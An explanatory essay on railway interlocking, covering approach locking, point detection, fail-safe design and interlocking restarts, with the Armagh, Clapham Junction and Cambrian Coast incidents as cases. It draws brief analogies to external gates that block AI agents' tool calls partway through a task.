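# When blocking an agent's action is itself the hazard: lessons from railway interlocking

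## How a railway interlocking works and what engineers mean by a safe state

A safety gate is a check that can refuse an action before it happens. Refusing one step of a task already under way may cause the kind of harm the gate exists to prevent, because the earlier steps have already changed things and the refusal can leave the task stopped at a point where nobody meant it to stop. Designers usually assume that a refusal leaves the world no worse than it was, which is mostly true for an action that stands alone.

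The problem now arises with AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions through software tools. Each action, such as writing a file or sending a payment, is a tool call. A gate outside the agent allows, refuses or holds each tool call before it runs. Suppose an agent opens a network port, copies some records through it and then needs to close it. If the gate refuses the last call, perhaps because firewall changes look suspicious, the port stays open to anyone who finds it.

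Railway engineers have faced this difficulty since the nineteenth century. A train driver cannot steer. Points (switches in American usage) are movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another, and on most lines a signaller controls them from a distance. The driver also cannot count on seeing an obstruction in time, because, as Pachl explains in *Railway Signalling Principles* (2021), a train generally needs more distance to stop than its driver can see. Drivers therefore rely on signals. A main signal gives a movement authority, permission to run to a stated place, often the next main signal. Except on slow lines, the driver also gets a warning early enough to stop before a signal at danger (a red one).

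A route is a stretch of track that the signalling equipment has set, locked and reserved for one train movement. A track circuit is an electric circuit through the rails that shows whether a train is on a section of track. An interlocking is the equipment that lets a signal show proceed only when the track, points and conflicting signals are in a safe combination, and keeps them that way.

### One train through a junction

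*Principles of Interlocking*, an online account of mechanical signalling, works through a junction small enough to follow completely. A branch leaves a main line at one set of points. Signals 1 and 2 face a train coming up to the points, 1 for the main line and 2 for the branch. Signals 3 and 4 face trains coming the other way, 3 from the main line and 4 from the branch. A fifth lever moves the points. The rules come to this:

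| To clear signal | Points must lie | Signals that must stay at danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (to the main line) | straight | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 (to the branch) | towards the branch | 1, 3, 4 |
| 3 (from the main line) | straight | 1, 2, and 4 because of the points |
| 4 (from the branch) | towards the branch | 1, 2, and 3 because of the points |

Signals 3 and 4 need no lock between them, since each requires the points in a position that rules out the other.

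Old signal boxes enforced these rules mechanically. Pulling one lever slid a bar into a notch on another and locked that lever in place. The signaller also had to move the points before clearing the signal, and return the signal to danger before moving the points again.

Builders of lever frames also had to account for partly pulled levers. If a signaller could shift two conflicting levers a few inches each, both might end up partway over. Good frames therefore engaged every lock in the first part of a lever's travel and released locks only in the last part, so a half-pulled lever blocked everything that a fully pulled one would block, without releasing any locks.

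Modern interlockings apply the same kind of rules through relays or software. Suppose a train needs to take the branch. A signaller, or a computer working from the timetable, requests the route that starts at signal 2. The interlocking looks up the points and track circuits the route needs and checks that no other route has reserved any of them. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015), a study of a station with 14 routes, uses this check as its test of a safe request. The interlocking then switches the points to the branch and locks them.

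After sending the command, the interlocking waits for detection, a report from the points that they are in the correct position. This is necessary because a point motor can fail or a stone can jam the rails. The guide at railwaysignalling.eu lists setting, locking and detecting as separate conditions for a train to receive authority to proceed. Once the route is locked, the interlocking rejects any request for a conflicting route, meaning one that shares some of the same track or points. Signal 2 clears only when all these conditions are met and the track circuits show that the route is free of trains.

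After the train passes the signal, the interlocking can release the route behind it section by section. As the train clears each section, the points there become free for another route, while the points under and ahead of the train stay locked. *Verification of railway interlocking* (2016) explains that this sequential release suits large stations because a second train can be given its route before the first has completed its own.

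Eriksson (2026), in *Why does it fail?*, writes the rule for clearing a signal in formal logic, so that software can search an interlocking's design for any situation that breaks it. The rule is that a signal may show proceed only if entry to its route is safe. The definitions behind it cover whether the route is locked, whether its points lie correctly, whether a conflicting route is locked and whether the whole route is free of trains. Because the rule restricts only when a signal may show proceed, an interlocking that kept every signal at danger for ever would satisfy it. The rule does not account for any harm caused by refusing to clear a signal, which is reasonable enough for a train waiting at a platform but an important omission for a train at full speed.

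### Saxby, Armagh and the Act of 1889

John Saxby, a carpenter who became a foreman at the Brighton railway works, patented his system in 1856. Before then, one of the most frequent causes of railway disasters was somebody changing the points while a train was passing over them, according to an obituary reprinted in Grace's Guide's *John Saxby*. The patent's title, quoted in Polunnio's *Saxby & Farmer*, describes a "mode of working simultaneously the points and signals", and Saxby's first machine moved both with one pull. In modern interlocking, the points move first and the signal only afterwards. *Principles of Interlocking* dates this arrangement to around 1860, when Saxby and several rivals were all building frames of that kind.

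Wider powers to compel the companies came after a collision in which interlocking played no part. On 12 June 1889 an excursion train carrying Sunday school children and others stalled near the top of a long climb outside Armagh, in the north of Ireland. Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002) transcribes the report by Major-General Hutchinson, the government's investigator. Elliott, the chief clerk in charge, decided to take the train on in two parts, and the crew uncoupled the rear ten vehicles from the front five. The vacuum brake released when the pipe between vehicles parted, so only a hand brake in the last carriage and some stones under the wheels held the rear part on the slope. As the driver tried to start, the front part rolled back a little, bumped the standing vehicles and set them moving.

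They ran about a mile and a half downhill and hit the next passenger train, which had left Armagh about 20 minutes after the excursion. By the time Hutchinson reported, on 8 July, 78 people had died.

Hutchinson thought an automatic brake would almost certainly have prevented the collision, because parting the pipe would have put the brake on and kept it on. He also thought the block system, which allows only one train at a time into a section of line, would have kept the second train at the platform and made the result much less serious. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* became law on 30 August, eleven weeks after the collision. It gave the Board of Trade, the responsible government department, power to order companies to adopt block working, to interlock points with signals, and to fit passenger trains with continuous brakes that apply themselves if the connection fails. The Act provided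 that the Board "may" make these orders, so each company's duty began only when the Board issued one.

### Which way a fault should fall

A brake that comes on when its pipe breaks is fail-safe, meaning that a fault puts the system in its safe state. A safe state is one in which the system can be left without harm for as long as necessary. How long the state can last matters as much as the rest of the definition, as the hand brake at Armagh showed.

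The track circuit is a good example of fail-safe design. A power source at one end of a section of track sends current along the rails to a relay, an electrically operated switch, at the other end. While the current reaches the relay, the relay stays up and the section shows as clear. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, so the current takes that shorter path, the relay drops, and the section shows as occupied. A broken wire also stops the current and drops the relay, so the section shows as occupied even with no train on it. Network Rail's *Track circuits explained* (2019) lists a broken rail, a blown fuse, cable theft and a loose connection among the faults that break the circuit.

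The trade magazine Rail Engineer points out that a track circuit can prove the absence of a train but not its presence, because a fault looks the same as a train. Signallers tolerate the false alarms because they err on the side of delaying trains. The circuit can also miss a train if heavy rust or dirt on the rails keeps the wheels from making contact, because current then still reaches the relay. Pachl describes the usual precaution, a rule that trains must run over each section at some minimum rate, typically once a day. If none has, the next driver must enter the section on sight, ready to stop short of any obstruction, unless staff can check by other means that it is clear.

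Engineers call a fault a right-side failure if it leaves the railway protected and a wrong-side failure if it removes protection. In Electropedia, the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, *wrong-side failure* (2017) specifies a fault that makes conditions for traffic less restrictive than they should be, while *right-side failure* (2017) requires that the fault "cannot result in any hazard to the safety of railway traffic". *Right side failure* (2023), from the European Union's rail agency, ERA, sets a weaker requirement that the fault not reduce the protection the signalling system normally provides.

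The ERA and Electropedia definitions of right-side failure differ only when stopping a train can hurt someone. If a fault stops a train in a dangerous place but leaves the signalling's own protection intact, it is a right-side failure under ERA's definition but not under Electropedia's, which excludes faults that create a hazard.

The worst wrong-side failure in modern British practice happened at Clapham Junction, in London, in 1988. *Summary of learning* (2023), from the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes how workers on a resignalling project left an old wire loose and uninsulated near other circuitry. The wire eventually touched that circuitry, and a signal that should have been at danger showed proceed. The driver who obeyed it ran into the train ahead, and 35 people died. A circuit that sets a signal to danger when current is lost protects against a broken wire, but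 not against a stray connection that supplies current where there should be none.

### What a stop takes for granted

The railway's default safe state is signals at danger and trains standing still. Every signal that guards points or a place where routes conflict normally shows stop, and the equipment must actively clear it. *Command, controlling and signalling*, from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, explains that when equipment fails, the railway controls the immediate risk by preventing train movements. Stopping is therefore the response to nearly every doubt. It is a good response if the train can stop in time, the place is safe to stand in, other trains stay away, and the train will stay stopped.

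A red signal cannot protect the track just beyond it from a fast train unless the driver has had enough warning to stop. On 26 October 2022 an empty passenger train was running at 110 mph through Derbyshire on green signals when it met an unexpected red. RAIB's *Wrong side signalling failure at Wingfield* records that the train could not stop before the signal. Workers had disconnected and reconnected that signal during track maintenance the night before, and the equipment went back into service with a fault that made it display its red and yellow lights wrongly. The distance a train needs to stop also varies. ORR notes that weather and contamination on the rails change braking distances significantly, and every train protection system depends on the brakes, including the European Train Control System, which can send movement authorities to the cab by radio. Because a train may be too close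 to stop, interlockings have approach locking, which keeps a route locked for a while if a signaller takes back a green signal in front of an approaching train.

An interlocking mostly cannot detect whether a train has stopped in a safe place. Its track circuits detect trains but not smoke in a tunnel, and a red signal will hold a train beside a fire just as it would in open country. Engineers place signals chiefly to keep trains apart, and a spot well clear of other trains may still be a bad place to leave several hundred passengers.

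A stopped train is an obstacle on the line, so it needs separate protection from other trains. At Armagh, the company's rule book required a guard to walk back 1,200 yards at once to stop any following train, but no one did. Block working and track circuits now protect stopped trains far more reliably, as long as the equipment detects them. If dirty rails prevent detection, the signal behind the train can clear, and stopping will have put the train in greater danger than moving would have.

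Safety also depends on whether the train will stay where it stopped. Hutchinson took a similar train to the Armagh slope and found that the hand brake alone could hold ten vehicles there, even when the front part bumped them. He concluded that either the guard had not applied the brake fully or a passenger had meddled with the handle after the guard climbed down to place stones. The excursion had been standing safely near the top of the hill, and Hutchinson judged that it would hardly have lost any time if Elliott had waited and asked the following train for a push.

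Trains also cannot wait indefinitely, because passengers eventually need to get off and other trains queue behind. ORR calls the stopped condition "safe in the short term". After that, staff use "degraded working", moving trains by spoken instructions and written procedures while the equipment is out of order. Network Rail runs trains at reduced speed then, in case something is on the line. ORR regards degraded working as inherently less reliable than normal signalling, because few engineering controls remain and safety depends on people following the process and communicating well.

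## Withdrawing permission from a train that is already approaching

A signaller can put a signal back to danger at any time, perhaps because of a reported obstruction or because another train needs the junction first. This is harmless when no train is near, but the driver of an approaching train may already have passed the last warning signal and be running at full speed towards points that the signaller now wants to move. Approach locking lets the signal go to danger immediately but keeps the points and conflicting routes beyond it locked until the train has passed or has had time to stop.

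At the junction from the previous section, signal 2 is showing proceed for a train to the branch when the signaller changes the plan and cancels the route. Signal 2 turns red at once, and the signal before it changes to a warning. The interlocking then checks the track circuits on the approach to signal 2. If they are all clear, it releases the route and the signaller can move the points straight away. If any of them detects a train, the points stay where they are, the other three signals stay at danger, and a timer starts.

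*Railway Electrical Lockings*, a tutorial for signal engineers from Railway Signalling Concepts, describes what happens next. If the driver stops at the red signal, the train waits until the timer runs out, after two minutes in this account, and the route then releases. If the driver cannot stop, the train passes the red signal and a second lock, called route locking, holds the points while the train runs over them. The train has to take the route already set for it, even though the signaller has cancelled that route.

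The lock needs to take effect before the train is too close to stop. Transport for NSW's *Signalling Control Systems* (2011), a specification for country lines in New South Wales, applies the lock once a driver has seen the signal at proceed, or has seen an earlier signal that implies it is at proceed. From then on the driver may be relying on the permission. The Australian Rail Track Corporation (ARTC) standard, *Common Signal Design Principles* (2015), has nearly the same rule for main signals. Where no track circuit covers the approach, the equipment cannot detect an approaching train, so ARTC applies the lock as soon as the signal clears.

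### Three grounds for release

Britain's rules on the subject were in RSSB's *Approach Locking and Train Operated Route Release* (1996), a standard in force from 1997 until newer ones replaced it in 2013. Railway Signalling Concepts' *Railway Route Release Circuits* sets out its conditions for release. Once the signal is back at danger, any one of these is enough:

1. The equipment has detected the train passing the signal, and the next lock is holding the route ahead of it.
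2. There is "reasonable assurance" that any approaching train has come to a stand at or before the signal.
3. There is proof that no train is approaching.

Track circuits can show that a train has passed or that none is coming. The interlocking generally registers a train as having passed when the first two sections beyond the signal become occupied and the first then clears while the second is still occupied. Track circuits cannot show that a train has stopped, because a standing train connects the rails just as a moving one does, so the standard requires only reasonable assurance that it has stopped. Engineers estimate how long an approaching train could need to stop, and the interlocking waits that long.

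The American definition of approach locking, in Title 49, section 236.760 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), includes a waiting period. The locking is electric and is effective while a train is approaching, "within a specified distance", a signal showing proceed. After that signal changes to its most restrictive indication, the locking must prevent any points in the route from moving, and any conflicting route from getting a proceed signal, until a predetermined time has passed.

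Railways must test the locking at least every two years. The *Signal & Train Control Compliance Manual*, used by US Federal Railroad Administration inspectors, describes the test. The tester clears the signal, connects the rails on the approach to imitate a train, and puts the signal back to stop. While the timer runs, the tester tries to move every set of points and clear every conflicting signal. The manual also requires the locking to be effective at the highest speed allowed on each route.

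Time locking is older and simpler than approach locking. Its definition, in section 236.768 of the same code, is almost identical, but no train has to be approaching. The timer runs after every cancellation, even if the nearest train is an hour away. A time lock can be purely mechanical and needs no track circuits on the approach. *Train signals* (2012), from the American magazine Trains, describes approach locking as a later advance that gave railways more flexibility without sacrificing safety.

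Time locking remains in use because it protects trains just as well. British practice has long allowed both kinds. RSSB's *Approach Locking* (1963) set separate terms for "comprehensive" locking, which checks the approach for trains, and for locking that applies whenever the signal clears. Railway Signalling Concepts explains that designers provide the comprehensive kind where always waiting for the timer would disrupt trains. On railways that follow German principles, according to Pachl, clearing a signal locks the whole route immediately, even if no train is near. To cancel the route, the signaller must then either wait for a time lock to expire or use a special command that the equipment records.

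Transport Canada's *Canadian Rail Operating Rules* include a manual version of this delay. A crew member must sometimes open a switch in a trackside box before letting a train proceed across a conflicting route. If no lights in the box show whether a train is approaching on that route, the crew member must wait at least five minutes after opening the switch.

### A train 400 metres from the signal

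Suppose a train is running at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, and can brake at a steady 0.7 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate:

27.8² ÷ (2 × 0.7) ≈ 550 m

The signal changes to red when the train is 400 m away, and the driver brakes at once. The speed at the signal is then

√(27.8² − 2 × 0.7 × 400) ≈ 14.5 m/s, or about 52 km/h.

Braking at 0.7 m/s², the train takes about 19 seconds to lose 13.2 m/s, so it passes the red signal about 19 seconds after the change. It stops about 150 m beyond the signal, after another 21 seconds.

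Power-operated points usually take only a few seconds to move. Without approach locking, a signaller could cancel the route, move the points and clear a signal for another train before the first one arrived. The first train would then enter the junction at 52 km/h with the points set for the other train. If the points were still moving when it reached them, it could derail.

With a two-minute timer, the train passes the signal while 101 seconds remain. Route locking takes over as the train enters the junction and keeps the points set for it. If the signal had changed when the train was 600 m away, the train would have stopped before the signal after about 40 seconds and waited the remaining 80. The timer works in both cases, so the interlocking does not need to predict whether the train will stop.

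The calculation assumes that the driver sees the change immediately, which may not happen. *Approach Distances And Times*, a June 1950 article by Dutton, a draftsman in the signal office of the New York, New Haven & Hartford railway, uses a 15-second margin throughout. At 100 km/h a train covers more than 400 m in 15 seconds, so a driver who took that long to react would pass the signal at full speed. The points would still be locked, because the train would arrive even sooner, after about 14 seconds.

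### How long the timer must run

A timer fails if it runs out while a train is still approaching the signal and can't stop before reaching it. Fast trains with poor brakes usually don't cause this failure, because they reach the signal before the timer expires. A train running at 100 km/h with no brakes covers 3.3 km in two minutes, so it will pass any signal nearer than that before a two-minute timer runs out.

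A slower train can need a longer timer. Dutton considers a train that reaches a warning signal just as the signaller cancels the route ahead. The driver has seen the warning signal at clear, may miss the change, and so may not brake until the main signal comes into view. If the train is going fast, it passes the main signal before the timer runs out, and route locking then holds the route. If it is going slowly enough, the driver can see the red and stop before reaching it. The timer has to be long enough for a train at the highest speed from which the driver can still stop within sight of the signal.

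In one of Dutton's examples, the warning signal stands 8,000 feet (2.4 km) before the main signal, which a driver can see from 1,000 feet. The critical speed is 20.5 mph. The timer runs for 315 seconds, which allows 15 for the driver to notice, 233 to travel to where the main signal becomes visible and 67 to stop. If the main signal is visible from only 400 feet, the critical speed falls to 15 mph and the timer has to run for 396 seconds. Poorer visibility makes the wait longer because the slowest train that could overrun takes longer to arrive.

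American railways were using a rougher rule at the time. The manual of the Association of American Railroads set the interval as the time a train would take at 30 mph to travel from a point 1,500 feet before the warning signal to the main signal. Dutton could find no definite reason for those values. For a warning signal 8,000 feet before the main signal, the rule gives about 216 seconds, well short of Dutton's 315.

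Dutton's method is also limited by fog. When visibility falls to 50 feet, it gives an interval that Dutton calls "ridiculously long." Unless heavy fog was common, Dutton preferred to warn the crews of slow trains to approach signals ready to stop, and to tell signallers to take particular care when changing routes, which means the lock alone no longer covers every case.

A signal display in the driver's cab shortens the wait, because the driver can see the change anywhere on the approach. For a heavy train at 45 mph that needs 7,000 feet to stop, Dutton calculates a wait of 227 seconds, which is the stopping time plus the usual 15 seconds. Radio can also carry a withdrawal directly to the cab.

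Most railways use standard timers and lengthen them where the layout requires it:

| Source | Main signals | Low-speed shunting signals |
|---|---|---|
| ARTC | 240 s, or 120 s on some layouts | 60 s, or 30 s in some freight yards |
| Transport for NSW | generally 120 s | 60 s |
| Railway Signalling Concepts | 120 s | not given |
| Dutton (worked examples) | 60 to 396 s | not given |

ARTC tells designers to increase the time as the distance between signals grows, for much the same reason as Dutton.

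All these figures depend on assumptions about braking. Dutton uses the braking distance of the longest and heaviest trains in the worst conditions, with a generous margin, and assumes the train slows at a constant rate. Its average speed while stopping is therefore half its initial speed, so a train that needs 3,000 feet to stop from 30 mph takes 136 seconds. Dutton considers this cautious because real braking force builds up gradually, so a train covers more of the distance at higher speed and stops sooner than calculated.

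Slippery rails can still make the assumption false. If the train in the earlier example could brake at only 0.2 m/s², it would take 139 seconds to stop from 100 km/h, longer than a two-minute timer. When the timer expired, the train would have travelled about 1.9 km and would still be moving at 14 km/h, with some 36 m to go before it stopped. The points would be free to move in front of it only if the signal stood within those last 36 m. If the signal stood any earlier on the line, the train would already have passed it and come under route locking. The gap is small, but no fixed timer can close it for every possible braking rate.

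### What the wait costs

If a train stops 40 seconds into a two-minute timer, the junction stays blocked for 80 seconds longer than necessary. At a busy station this quickly delays other trains. RSSB's *Approach Locking* (1988), a revision of the 1963 British principles, reduced the release times for major stations and critical junctions.

Sydney had a related problem with trains that had already passed the signal. In *Quick Release of Approach Locking*, a design proposal for the New South Wales rail operator RailCorp, Greaves (2005) explains that RailCorp had simplified its newer computer interlockings by removing a feature that released approach locking when a train passed a main signal. The lock then released only when the whole approach was clear or 120 seconds had elapsed, so a second train following closely would occupy the approach and keep the lock on after the first had gone through.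 In parts of the city, signals stood as little as 50 m apart, and a two-minute wait could greatly disrupt the timetable.

Greaves proposed restoring the quick release by using the first two track circuits beyond the signal, A and B. As a train passes, both are clear at first, then A is occupied, then both are occupied, and finally A clears while B is still occupied. The interlocking can take this sequence as evidence that the train has passed the signal and that route locking now protects it.

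A track circuit fails safe by reporting a train when it is faulty. Here that behaviour becomes a hazard, because the false report counts towards proof that a train has passed. If a fault imitated the full sequence of a passing train while a real one was still approaching, the interlocking could unlock the points in front of it. Several kinds of fault can disturb both circuits in the sequence at once, including a short circuit in the insulated joint between them and fluctuations in traction current caused by trains on other lines, possibly kilometres away.

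Greaves compared three designs that differ in how strictly they check the sequence. The loosest does not require A to have been occupied alone at any point. The second does, but tolerates gaps and reversals afterwards. The strictest requires each state to follow the last in the correct order, and if the circuits briefly go back a step, they must repeat the progression from there. Greaves put the relative chance of a false release at 1 in 32, 1 in 64 and 1 in 256 respectively, assuming that a fault affecting both circuits is equally likely to produce any of the four combinations. RailCorp had too little data on track circuit failures to turn these figures into real probabilities, so they only rank the designs.

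The proposal recommends the strictest design, which is hardly more complicated than the others. Greaves also argues that the danger is small in practice because the signal could not have cleared unless both circuits were working, and equipment that has just worked is unlikely to fail in the next few minutes.

An older arrangement had also checked the track circuit immediately before the signal. Greaves decided not to require that circuit to show a train, because other faults might then release the lock only when a train was standing or moving there, "when the danger would be greatest". If a train stops short of the signal, the quick release does not apply and the timer still has to run, because track circuits beyond the signal cannot detect a train that has not reached them.

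### Permission and protection as separate acts

In a signal box with only mechanical interlocking, putting the signal lever back withdraws the train's permission by turning the signal to danger, but it also removes protection by freeing the points lever. RailSafe, an Australian collection of railway operating rules, therefore warns signallers not to return the signal lever until the train has stopped or passed completely beyond the points. This keeps the points locked only because the signal stays at proceed. A signaller who changes their mind about letting the train proceed cannot use the signal to stop it without breaking that rule.

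Approach locking separates the lever's two effects, withdrawing the train's permission and unlocking the points. Network Rail's *Signalling Principles Handbook* (2020) separately requires that an approaching train be kept safe after its permission is withdrawn and that the locking be released "once it is safe to do so". A signaller can withdraw permission on suspicion alone, because the points will not move as a result. Releasing the locking requires evidence about the train, or a wait long enough to substitute for that evidence.

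The same separation is possible for an AI agent. Suppose a gate stops an agent halfway through moving customer records from one database to another. The gate can block all further tool calls immediately and still keep other programs from changing those records until someone has checked which ones moved. If cancelling the task also unlocks the records, other programs may start working on them while only some have been moved.

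Withdrawing permission late can still cause problems on the railway. Dutton warns that a driver who sees a signal change just ahead may become confused and apply the emergency brakes unnecessarily. This is one reason Dutton extends the approach section at least 500 feet before the first clear signal, so that the signaller knows a train is coming before its driver reaches that signal.

Approach locking also holds the points for the route already set, even when another route would be safer. Suppose the signaller cancelled the branch route because a tree had fallen across the branch line. The points would stay set towards the tree until the timer expired or the train had passed over them, even if the main line was empty. A track circuit might not detect the tree, and the interlocking cannot compare the risk of hitting it with the risk of moving points in front of a train.

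## Points that have half moved, and interlockings that restart

Approach locking keeps points still while a train may be coming. Once it releases, the signaller can move them, and for a few seconds they are set for neither line. A set of points has two movable rails, called switches, linked so that when one lies against the fixed rail beside it, the other stands clear of the opposite fixed rail. Halfway through a movement, both stand clear. If a train arrives then from the undivided end, the wheels on each side follow the fixed rail on that side. The fixed rails diverge, and the wheels drop between them.

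Railways sometimes derail a vehicle deliberately. Transport for NSW's *Signalling Design Principle Part 14* (2023), a since-superseded standard for the lines around Sydney, describes catchpoints, which lead a runaway's wheels into a widening gap so that it derails before reaching a running line. Ordinary points left halfway would derail a passenger train in much the same way.

### Proving where the points are

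The interlocking clears a signal only after detection. For power-operated points that a train meets from the undivided end, ARTC requires detection to cover the closed switch, the open switch and the lock (a bolt that holds the switches in place). All three must be correct before the signal clears and for as long as it shows proceed. If the lock disengages in front of a train, the signal goes back to danger. If one control moves several sets of points together, as at a crossover between parallel tracks, every set must be detected.

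Transport for NSW's specification for country lines does not allow equipment to register points as being in one position merely because they are not in the other, so it requires separate wiring for each position. With a single circuit that showed only "straight" or "not straight", points stuck halfway would register as set for the branch, and a signal could clear over them. With two circuits, stuck points register as being in neither position.

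The relay circuits in that specification also fix the order of events. If the points at the junction lie straight and the signaller requests the branch, the interlocking first cancels the lock for the straight position, which blocks every route that needs the points straight. Cancelling the lock also removes the "straight" detection, and only then can the motor start. The "branch" detection appears when the switches and lock have arrived and their position matches the command. The interlocking therefore never shows the old position while the points are moving.

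A light on the signaller's panel flashes while detection is missing. According to RailSafe, this can mean the points are out of position, the lock has not engaged or the points are still moving. The signaller cannot tell which from the light alone, but the signals stay at danger in all three cases.

### Points that stop midway

If a stone jams the switches, the interlocking cannot detect the points in position, and the signals over them stay at danger. ARTC also requires a timer that cuts power to the motor once it has run for more than three times its normal time, which is twelve seconds for points that usually take four. Commanding the points to the other position resets the timer, so the signaller can try returning them to where they started.

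If that fails too, someone has to go to the points and wind them across with a crank handle. Under Transport for NSW's Sydney standard, the handle stays in a locked box connected to the interlocking. Removing the handle sets all signals for movements over the points to stop, keeps them there and disconnects the motor.

A train may already have passed one of those signals when the worker takes the handle out. The standard therefore tells designers to place the box far enough from the points that such a train would reach them before the worker does, given the trains' speed, the distance from the signal and the walking time. The walk serves the same purpose as the timer in approach locking.

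### Keeping points still under a train

While a train occupies the track circuit over a set of points, the interlocking locks the points in their current position. This depends on the circuit detecting the train continuously. If the relay briefly picks up under a train just as a command arrives, the points could start to move between the train's wheels.

Transport for NSW's country specification uses a delay to guard against a brief false "clear" from the track circuits. The circuits must show clear continuously for at least one second before the points become free. The specification also forbids the equipment to store commands. If the points are not free within about a second of the signaller's request, the request lapses and the signaller must repeat it. Otherwise, a stored request could move the points at the first false "clear".

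The Sydney standard adds an isolating relay, which disconnects the points motor when a signal clears for a train approaching from the undivided end. The motor stays disconnected until the signal is back at danger, approach locking has released and the track circuits approaching and over the points are clear. While the motor is disconnected, a stray current like the one at Clapham Junction could reach the point controls without moving the points. Transport for NSW exempts some computer-based interlockings whose design already prevents such false outputs.

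### Letting a started movement finish

An occupied track circuit over electrically operated points can stop them from starting to move. But if the circuit changes to occupied after the points have started moving, ARTC and Transport for NSW both require that it not prevent them from completing the movement.

Neither standard gives a reason, but the possible causes of a circuit showing occupied during the movement suggest one. The track circuits had to be clear before the motor started, so either a circuit has failed or a train has entered the section without permission. If the circuit has failed, stopping the motor would leave the points halfway for no benefit. Finishing the movement puts them in a known position, where the interlocking can lock and detect them. Main signals for routes over the points stay at danger anyway, because the circuit still shows occupied.

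If a train has run past a red signal, points stopped halfway would probably derail it. Suppose the points need four seconds to move, and have been moving for one second when a train travelling at 54 km/h (15 m/s) enters the track circuit, 60 m away from them. The train will reach the points in four seconds. If they are allowed to keep moving, they will finish one second before it arrives.

Finishing the movement would not save a train only 20 m away, because the train would reach the switches in 1.3 seconds, while they were still moving. A train that does get across may also enter a line where it has no authority to be, possibly with another train on it. Still, completing the movement gives the overrunning train some chance of staying on the rails. Once the motor starts, the movement must be completed, so the interlocking makes all its checks before then.

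### Releasing the route behind the train

The interlocking releases a route section by section behind a train, but ARTC requires the points ahead to stay locked while any track circuit between the signal and those points is occupied.

Releasing part of a route can allow a conflict that locking the whole route would have prevented. Once the points behind a train are free, the interlocking could set them for a shunting movement coming the other way. The low-speed signal for that movement can show proceed even with a train on the track ahead, because drivers who pass it must be ready to stop short of any obstruction. ARTC therefore requires the train's route to keep the opposing signal at danger where occupied track circuits alone would not.

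The interlocking also reserves some track beyond the next signal, called an overlap, in case the driver stops a little late. Points in the overlap can be released once the train has stopped at that signal. ARTC judges this from elapsed time, as it does for approach locking. For a last track circuit of up to 200 m, the designer calculates how long a train would take to cross it at 15 km/h and rounds up to the next multiple of 15 seconds. A 200 m circuit takes 48 seconds to cross, so the points stay locked for 60 seconds.

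### What an interlocking knows after a power cut

When an interlocking restarts, it can read some facts from the track again, such as which circuits are occupied and how the points lie. The track does not show which routes were reserved for moving trains, whether an approach-locking timer was running, or what speed restrictions a signaller had entered. The interlocking must either have stored that information before the restart or rely on assumptions instead.

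Relay interlockings keep part of their state in the relays themselves when the power fails. In Transport for NSW's country specification, the relays that record how the points are locked have magnetic latches, so they hold their positions without current. A different relay must be energised for a signal to show proceed, and it drops when the power fails. It does not pick up again by itself, so the signal stays at danger after the power returns until the signaller acts. If a train was approaching at the time, approach locking remains in force and keeps the route locked for it.

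A power cut can also look like a passing train. Track circuits show occupied when they lose current, and this design releases approach locking when two circuits beyond the signal show occupied. Greaves worried that track circuit faults could produce a similar false indication. The specification requires an extra relay to block the release whenever a supply interruption would otherwise cause it.

Computer-based interlockings have the same problem with data in memory. To start cautiously, an interlocking holds signals at danger, locks points where they lie and treats any section not proved clear as occupied. If these assumptions are wrong, trains are delayed, but wrongly assuming that a route is free could cause a collision.

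Designers still have to work out which value is restrictive for each kind of data. An empty list of movement authorities keeps every train where it is, but trains can run at full line speed if the list of speed restrictions is empty. In October 2017, a signalling computer in Wales restarted with no speed restrictions in its memory.

### The Cambrian Coast, October 2017

The Cambrian lines, which run from Shrewsbury to the Welsh coast, have used a pilot installation of the European Rail Traffic Management System since 2011. A computer called the radio block centre (RBC), in the control centre at Machynlleth, sends movement authorities and speed limits by radio to a screen in the driver's cab. There are no lineside signals, and no trackside signs for temporary speed restrictions. Signallers enter temporary restrictions through a separate system called GEST, which passes them to the RBC.

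RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) reports that seven temporary restrictions were in force, all on the approaches to level crossings where users needed more time to see a train coming. Late on 19 October, equipment on a train at Machynlleth requested part of a movement authority that it had already given up and that now belonged to another train. The RBC detected the conflict and restarted itself, as its designers had intended. RAIB agreed that a controlled restart is safer than letting the software respond unpredictably to a situation its programmers had not foreseen. These restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year.

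During the restart, the RBC issued no authorities to the three trains in the area. Normal working resumed at about 23:19, and the trains continued to their destinations after a short delay. But the RBC kept temporary restrictions in volatile memory, which a restart erases, and relied on GEST to send them again. This time GEST sent nothing for the coast line, so the RBC ran as if there were no restrictions there.

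The signallers had to check the restrictions on the GEST screen against a printed list before unlocking the RBC. The screen showed all seven in place, marked with green flags, and the unlock button became available, so they let trains run.

Three trains ran on the line the next morning, and their drivers reported nothing wrong. At about 10:02 a fourth, the 08:52 from Machynlleth to Pwllheli, ran at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber. Nobody was hurt. If a user at a crossing can see 200 m along the track, a train comes into view 24 seconds before it arrives at 30 km/h, but only 9 seconds before at 80 km/h. The driver reported a fault with the information on the cab display, and a technician found that the restrictions were not reaching any train.

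### One failure behind both the data and the check

The GEST server ran several small programs, or threads, side by side. The Operation thread sent restrictions to the RBC. It also compared the restrictions held by the RBC with those the signallers had entered, and sent the result to their screen. RAIB concluded that this thread had stopped, probably because of a corrupted entry in the GEST database. RAIB could not be certain of the cause because staff deleted the database and overwrote the logs while restoring service.

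With the Operation thread stopped, GEST could neither reload the restrictions nor update the screen. The thread sent the screen only changes, so the screen kept showing the last data it had received before the restart. The threads that handled communication with the RBC and the screen were still running and checked their links every half second. No alarm sounded, because those links were working and nothing monitored the Operation thread.

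In laboratory tests, the failure produced an "unknown exception" message on a terminal in the equipment room, where nobody normally worked. It also changed how the flags came back after a restart. The flags normally turn red, disappear and return in green one at a time, but with the thread stopped they all returned at once. The procedure did not require signallers to watch for this difference.

The thread could have stopped well before 19 October. The RBC would have gone on sending the correct restrictions from its own memory until it restarted, which erased the last working copy. Before then, the signallers would have noticed a problem only if they had tried to change a restriction.

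The European specification required SIL 4, the highest of four safety integrity levels, which corresponds to about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. GEST was designed only to SIL 2. Its supplier, Ansaldo STS, added the signallers' check to compensate for the lower level, but this could work only if the screen got its information independently of the upload. Nobody had written down this independence as a requirement, and the software team in Spain probably did not know about it.

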